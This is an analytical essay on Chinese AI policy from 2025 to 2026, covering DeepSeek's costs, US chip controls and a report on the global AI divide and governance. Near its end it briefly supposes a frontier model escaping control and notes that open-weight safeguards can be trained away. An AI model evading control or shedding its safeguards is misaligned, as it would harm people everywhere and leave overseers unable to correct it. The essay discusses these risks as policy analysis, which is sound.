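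DeepSeek got the cost down partly through a design called "mixture of experts". A conventional model uses all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every word it processes. V3, the model underneath R1, divides many of them among specialist sections and sends each word to only a few. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion at a time, which saves computing both in training and in use. *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (Wu Yanjun, 2025), an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes the general approach as making up for hardware with software (以软补硬).

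Fang and colleagues see this as a basis for "intelligent public goods" (智能公共物品), their term for AI models, data and computing power treated as shared infrastructure and not only as private assets. They want people to be able to obtain these resources, inspect them, work on them together and adapt them to local needs, but they do not want to abolish commercial incentives.

Economists define a public good more strictly, as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. Street lighting is the usual example. R1's downloadable parameters come close, because copying them does not use them up and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies. The computing power needed to run them meets neither condition, because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another and its owner can refuse to rent it out. A poorer country that adopts a free model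 may therefore still depend on the same cloud companies, though HKU Business School notes that developers can also make versions of R1 small enough to need far less hardware.

DeepSeek's R1 is easier to access and adapt than to inspect. Fang and colleagues criticize leading developers for keeping both their parameters and their training data secret. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its methods, but it did not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check what the model learned from. The company could also keep its next model to itself, and users would not have the say that a city usually has over its street lighting.

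The 2026 paper *中国开源人工智能大模型对弥合全球数字鸿沟的贡献及风险应对* agrees with Fang that Chinese open models narrow the digital divide. It also finds legal conflicts over which country's rules apply to cross-border data and how open-source licences fit with intellectual property law.

Some Chinese writers see free models chiefly as a way to win. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares them to Mao's tactic of "encircling the cities from the countryside". In this account, China uses open models to bring foreign developers and the Global South under its influence, then builds dominance from there. An editorial in the Beijing Cultural Review is closer to Fang's view. According to ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, it contrasts the "runaway tech capital" of the United States with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach.

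Di's reading is compatible with Fang's, since a gift can help both giver and recipient. Fang himself said in 2020 that public goods would help China's reputation. The contrast between greedy American firms and generous Chinese ones is harder to defend. Meta, one of the companies in Fang's account of lock-in, released its Llama models for anyone to download. According to a Global Times commentary (2025), Alibaba has since overtaken Meta, with more than 200 open models and over 100,000 variants built on them by others. Alibaba also rents out cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to give away models that need a lot of it.

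### What the training bill leaves out

The $5.57 million figure is for V3, not R1. DeepSeek calculated it in its December 2024 technical report on V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

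The comparison with GPT-4 is fairer than this suggests, because the $78 million estimate for GPT-4 also covers computing and not the whole research programme. On that basis, V3 cost about 7 percent as much. The larger problem is that V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the price of training a model to a given standard had been falling quickly in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He was arguing for tighter chip controls and had an interest in playing DeepSeek down. If he was right, DeepSeek's advantage was perhaps fivefold, which is impressive but far from twentyfold.

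DeepSeek lowered the cost of building a model close to the frontier, but it did not show that a newcomer could build one for $6 million. A government that based its AI budget on that figure would set aside far too little.

### Do the chip controls bind?

American controls on technology have widened considerably since Fang wrote his columns. A Fudan University analysis describes how the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tightly guarding a few critical technologies expanded to cover chips, manufacturing equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. The analyst thinks the second Trump administration has moved on to competing for dominance of the entire global AI ecosystem.

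Li thought DeepSeek had broken the "superstition" that a lead in chipmaking guarantees a lead in AI, but R1 supports a weaker claim. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits and that the United States banned from sale to China in October 2023. R1 is good evidence that a skilled team can do a lot with somewhat weakened American chips, but not that it could manage without them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. His remark is a problem for both Li's claim and the impossible triangle, which heavily emphasizes capital.

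Huanqiu's *中国AI的当下与未来*, a survey of Chinese AI, concedes that Chinese hardware is a generation behind. It argues that Huawei's Ascend chips can make up for this when engineers combine them in large clusters with suitable software, and says that DeepSeek trained its R2 model on them. But the Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek ran into trouble training R2 on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

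Other Chinese commentary in 2025 was cautious about the overall race. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Falls Short of Shaking the De Facto U.S.-China AI Landscape*, by a writer with 40 years in Silicon Valley, held that DeepSeek had narrowed the gap but had not changed the general picture much. OpenAI released o3-mini within two weeks of R1, and HKU Business School reports that o3-mini scored 87.3 percent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1.

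More optimistic writers could point to Stanford University's AI Index. According to the Global Times commentary, the index showed that the overall gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 17.5 percent in 2023 to 0.3 percent. Those figures come from a single test of general knowledge, on which the best models all came close to the maximum score. In the same index, American models still led by 8.1 points on a test that combines images and text.

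Evidence from late 2026 on the effect of US controls seems mixed at first. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report on American firms that had adopted Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Controls had not stopped Chinese companies from making models that Americans wanted. In the same month, The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot was among the companies that had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely.

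These two reports are compatible, given where the computing power came from. Chinese developers made good models under the controls partly because the controls had a large gap, which a new American rule began to close in November 2026. The controls therefore probably limit how fast Chinese companies can improve their models more than whether they can make useful ones. Customers who want a cheap model that works may not notice the effect for some time.

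Fang's 2022 forecast has only partly held up. He expected Washington to carry on until the two countries reached a new balance, and it has. But he also thought it might stop once Chinese companies could beat American ones in world markets. Chinese models have now won customers inside the United States, and the committee chairmen behind the congressional report responded by proposing to bar those models from federal contract work.

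## The global AI divide and who writes the rules, 2025 to 2026

Fang used the Collingridge dilemma to think about ChatGPT in 2023, and in 2025 Fang and Song Keyang applied it to governments that try to regulate AI together. Their paper, *全球AI治理的科林格里奇困境* ("The Collingridge dilemma in global AI governance"), appeared in the journal 未来传播 with a subtitle about "multidimensional challenges" and "collaborative governance pathways". The official English edition of *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, the April 2026 report by Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), cites the paper to support its argument that governments have politicized AI.

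In the 2026 report, Fang and colleagues also explain why the dilemma is harder to escape internationally. A single government can pass a law when it notices a harm at home, but governments acting together must first agree on what counts as a harm, and Fang and colleagues think they start from very different worries. By the time they agree, the leading products and technical standards are in place, and whoever profits from them has reason to resist change. Fang and colleagues propose working through the United Nations, with developing countries helping to define risks, set standards and design the tools of regulation, not merely attending the discussions. That would be fairer, but involving more countries in the drafting usually slows it down, and delay makes the dilemma worse.

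### Three stages of digital inequality

Fang and colleagues distinguish three digital divides. The first is in access to the internet, and the second is in the skills to use it. The third, the AI divide (智能鸿沟), is in computing power, algorithms, data, talent, organizational ability and rules.

A farmer with a phone signal who has learned to look up crop prices may ask a chatbot about a diseased plant. The answer may suit a different climate and be in a language the farmer only half reads, and the company providing it could start charging at any time. Better phone skills would not fix these problems, so Fang and colleagues describe the AI divide as more "exogenous" than the earlier ones, meaning that outside forces such as investment flows and platform owners do more to cause it. They also think it is harder to see, because a computer's answer looks neutral.

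More than a billion people use AI chatbots every week, but the Global South lags far behind the Global North, according to a United Nations report that Yang (2026) cites in *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*. The numbering of the stages is a little misleading, since it suggests that countries have finished the earlier ones. Around two billion people still have no internet connection, and Fang and colleagues themselves list broadband as a priority.

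### Six dimensions of the AI divide

The first dimension is readiness. The International Monetary Fund scores economies on digital infrastructure, workforce, innovation and regulation. Vota (2026) reports in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* that advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. Fang and colleagues write that the index covers 142 economies, but the IMF article they cite, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024), gives 174. This error doesn't affect their argument. A bigger problem is their claim that countries below a threshold of readiness get only demonstration projects and dependence on foreign suppliers. The averages show that poorer countries are less prepared, but not that the benefits suddenly begin at a certain level of readiness.

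The report makes a more serious mistake about business gains, the second dimension. Fang and colleagues write that private AI investment reached about $315.9 billion worldwide in 2024 and credit the figure to Stanford University's AI Index. In the index's chapter on the economy, Kariuki (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gives $252.3 billion for all corporate AI investment that year, including mergers and acquisitions, so private investment alone must have been lower. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts private investment at $344.66 billion in 2025, up 127.5 percent, which implies about $151 billion for 2024. The $315.9 billion very probably comes from the market research firm IDC, which published the same figure for worldwide AI spending on information technology in 2024, according to Sun (2025), *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元*.

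The correction strengthens Fang's case. Private investment in the United States, at $109.1 billion, would be about 35 percent of the world total using the report's figure, but is about 72 percent using Stanford's.

Stanford's data also support the claim that using AI is different from profiting from it. The share of organizations using AI rose from 55 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in 2024, yet most of those reporting savings put them below 10 percent, and the most common revenue gain was under 5 percent. Fang and colleagues go further, arguing that large companies collect most of the returns. They report that more than 60 percent of large companies are testing or running AI projects, compared with less than 40 percent of the smallest firms. This is decent evidence of unequal use but little evidence of who profits.

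Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of the six. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data centre capacity, a figure Fang and colleagues take from a 2025 New York Times article. Donated chips alone would not change this, because a data centre also needs steady electricity, cooling and affordable loans. According to the report, about 90 percent of data centres are in North America, Europe and East Asia, which puts China on the rich side of the divide by this measure.

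Fang and colleagues distinguish two problems with data. "Data poverty" means that the training data contain too few examples of a group for a model to recognize its members properly. "Cultural alignment bias" means that the group is in the data, but the model sorts its members into categories that do not fit. In the first case, a lender's system might reject a market trader who has no record of digital payments. In the second, it might have the trader's records but wrongly classify a seasonal income as unreliable. Yoo (2026), a Korean engineering professor, calls the reliance on Northern data and Western values "data colonization" in the talk *AI Can Exacerbate the Intelligence Divide*. The imbalance is plausible because English dominates the web, but the phrase is an opinion about it and does not measure how much worse the models work for those left out.

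Melina reports that AI could endanger a larger share of jobs in richer countries, with 33 percent at risk in advanced economies, 24 percent in emerging ones and a smaller share in low-income countries. Fang and colleagues focus more on how AI work is divided between countries. Some countries design models and own platforms, while others label data and screen disturbing content for low pay, with few protections and some risk to the workers' mental health. They attribute this finding to the Brookings Institution, but their footnote leads to an article from another Washington think-tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

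### The rule gap

The sixth dimension is the "rule gap" (规则鸿沟), which Fang and colleagues consider the easiest to overlook. They argue that rich countries worry most about the safety of frontier models, technological competition and high-risk uses. Most poorer countries have more urgent uses for AI in farming, health care, schools and public administration. If rich countries write the rules, those rules may apply to everyone but mainly address rich countries' concerns.

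If an international standard required every medical AI system to pass an expensive audit, a large American supplier would pay for it, but a small firm in Kampala that had adapted a free model to read X-rays might have to close, leaving its patients a day's journey from the nearest radiologist. The rule would harm Ugandan patients most, even though it treated both companies equally.

There is good evidence that many countries have little part in drafting the rules. In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI examined seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. It is harder to show that the rules would be very different if those countries had taken part.

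The contrast between rich and poor countries' agendas is also oversimplified. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), in *分化的南方* ("The divided South"), sort developing countries by their capacity to govern AI and the norms they favour, rather than treating the Global South as a single bloc. A country that trains its own models will want different rules from one that rents them. Poorer countries also face frontier risks. A hospital with an old computer system and no security staff is an easier target for an AI-assisted attack than a bank in London.

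Some Chinese scholars take a more relaxed view of the disagreement. A security specialist at Tsinghua University, in a commentary for the Philippine Daily Inquirer (2025), calls the competition to define AI risk "collective learning" and a necessary step for global governance. Fang and colleagues see it more as a struggle over power, because whoever defines the risk also decides who pays for compliance.

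### Five recommendations

| Recommendation | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Open models, following DeepSeek | Free models and tools that can run on slow connections; regional centres with shared computing time; a minimum safety floor |
| Multilateral governance | Action on the UN's Global Digital Compact; a shared library of data and models; a real role for developing countries in setting standards |
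| National capacity | Broadband, clean energy and modest computing centres; AI literacy and job retraining |
| People-centred use | Human rights assessments, human review, explanations and appeals for high-risk decisions |
| Data sharing and local control | Regional data pools for farming, health and disaster warning; limits on exclusive control by platforms |

In the report's first recommendation, Fang and colleagues write that the bottleneck for most developing countries is often whether an organization can turn a model into a service, and less often whether a model exists. They therefore want money for adapting models to local languages, training users and collecting feedback. This is sensible advice, but it weakens their larger claim that technological innovation like DeepSeek's is the "fundamental engine" for closing the divide, because a clinic with no one to maintain its software gains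 little from a cheaper model.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, is a set of shared commitments on digital technology and AI. Fang and colleagues want to turn it into enforceable arrangements, including an international scientific and advisory body with better regional balance. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, so part of this recommendation was under way before they published it.

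In the report, Fang and colleagues warn governments against buying the most advanced equipment and recommend building national capacity with computing centres that match each country's budget and needs. They also recommend retraining, especially for women, young people and low-skilled workers. They suggest that the UN Development Programme and development banks help with planning, but they do not estimate the cost of these measures.

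The fourth recommendation, the strictest, covers AI systems that help decide whom the police watch, who receives welfare, who gets a job or a loan, and which patients a doctor sees first. Fang and colleagues would require a human rights impact assessment, human review of decisions, an explanation of the result and a way to appeal. These uses closely resemble the high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act, which also requires human oversight. On this point, a rich region's rules seem to suit the needs of poorer countries fairly well.

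### China's official proposals

China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum. The essay *人工智能时代的全球治理* summarizes it as a call to put people first, oppose technological hegemony and digital monopoly, and give the UN the main role. In the Initiative, China also asked developers to keep AI under human control.

A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2025), of Peking University, presented China's position at the conference as a choice of consultation over technological confrontation. A Fudan University report from July 2026 says the plan has since moved from principles to projects, including open models, training and shared infrastructure. It also warns against letting such cooperation create a new technological dependence, a useful caution for both exporters and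 importers of AI.

China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

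Fang's group follows the official line on most of the large questions. It opposes monopoly and exclusive alliances, favours open technology, and wants more say for the Global South and a central role for the UN. Fang and colleagues reject the "zero-sum game" of geopolitics, a phrase also used in a People's Daily commentary by Huan Yu Ping (2026) in July. Their report was one of several on similar themes. The think-tank programme that published it includes 60 institutions, according to China Daily (2025). In April, the World Internet Conference (2026) also promoted a study by Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, which calls developing countries "rule-takers" and offers its own five-part framework.

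Fang's group mostly adds detail. Its impossible triangle offers a reason the divide persists, while the official documents mainly assert that it should close. Its attention to organizational capacity is also useful to a ministry that has a free model but doesn't know what to do next. The demand for a mandatory human rights assessment for predictive policing is notable from a group so close to Chinese internet diplomacy, since Chinese police are keen users of such systems. The report addresses this demand to the world in general and does not discuss how China would meet it.

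### A public good or a bid for influence

Critics see China's proposals as a way to gain influence over the countries they are meant to help. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, three days before China announced its own plan. The US plan includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

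The new organization gives this view some support. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That fits oddly with China's years of insisting on the UN as the main channel. China hosts the headquarters, and the European founders that Stan lists are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. Brazil and Indonesia also joined, and neither simply follows Beijing.

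China Economic Review also reports that Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Spread over more than a hundred countries, that is fewer than ten places per country each year. The pledge may earn some goodwill, but it would do very little to narrow the divide.

Influence and help can go together. A country that joined would benefit from asking whether it could change the organization's rules, move its data elsewhere or use models from other suppliers. Fang and colleagues write that developing countries should take part in defining the rules, which is a good standard here. They apply it to the rules of high-income countries, but it applies equally well to a body in Shanghai.

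### Development and safety

The main objection to Fang's programme is that it spreads powerful models quickly with too little attention to what they might be able to do. A model that helps a chemist in Lagos design a medicine might also help someone else design a poison. If the model is open-weight, users can also remove its safeguards with further training.

Fang and colleagues anticipate part of this. They write that low barriers must not lead to "high-risk diffusion", and their minimum safety requirements for open models are basic evaluation benchmarks, checks for bias, labels showing where data came from and ways of tracing responsibility. They also argue that closed models prevent the public from examining bias and safety risks, which is a fair criticism of the leading American developers' secrecy.

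These minimum standards are too weak for the danger in question, however. Checks for bias and labels on data would not reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The benchmarks might, but the report does not specify tests for dangerous capabilities or who could stop the release of a model that failed them. Openness lets outsiders find a problem, but by then anyone who wants to exploit it also has the model. Human review protects people from a bad decision by a bank or a welfare office, but it does nothing about a user who means to cause harm.

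Near its end, the report states that "不发展是最大的不安全", or "not developing is the greatest insecurity". This is reasonable for a country with too few doctors and teachers, where the harm from going without is certain and the harm from frontier AI is not, but it is much harder to defend as a general ranking of dangers. Two years earlier, Fang, Zhong and Song had warned of a new control crisis whose gravest form could overturn the social order. The English edition of the 2026 report cites six of Fang's earlier papers, but not the one with this warning.

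The two positions are partly compatible. A country can be insecure because it lacks AI, while the world becomes less secure because AI spreads faster than anyone can govern it. The report recommends balancing development, fairness and security, but it needed to explain how to do this when the two positions conflict, for instance when a model would be useful to both clinics and criminals.

Official Chinese thinking puts more emphasis on safety than the report's closing line does. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, treat security as the centre of China's global AI policy. The World Internet Conference's study of AI safety, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, lists weak explanations, fragile systems and rising misuse among the risks. In July 2026 Xi promised to balance development with security and keep AI "controllable".

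Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has won the Nobel and Turing prizes, gave a starker warning in July 2025 at the Shanghai conference where China announced its action plan. He said that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten human survival, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025). The report Fang's group published nine months later did not discuss that danger. Hinton's warning complicates the idea of a rule gap, which treats frontier safety as mainly a concern of rich countries. If a model escaped control, a country that had wanted AI only for its farms and schools would face the consequences too, and it would probably have had no say in how the developer tested the model.
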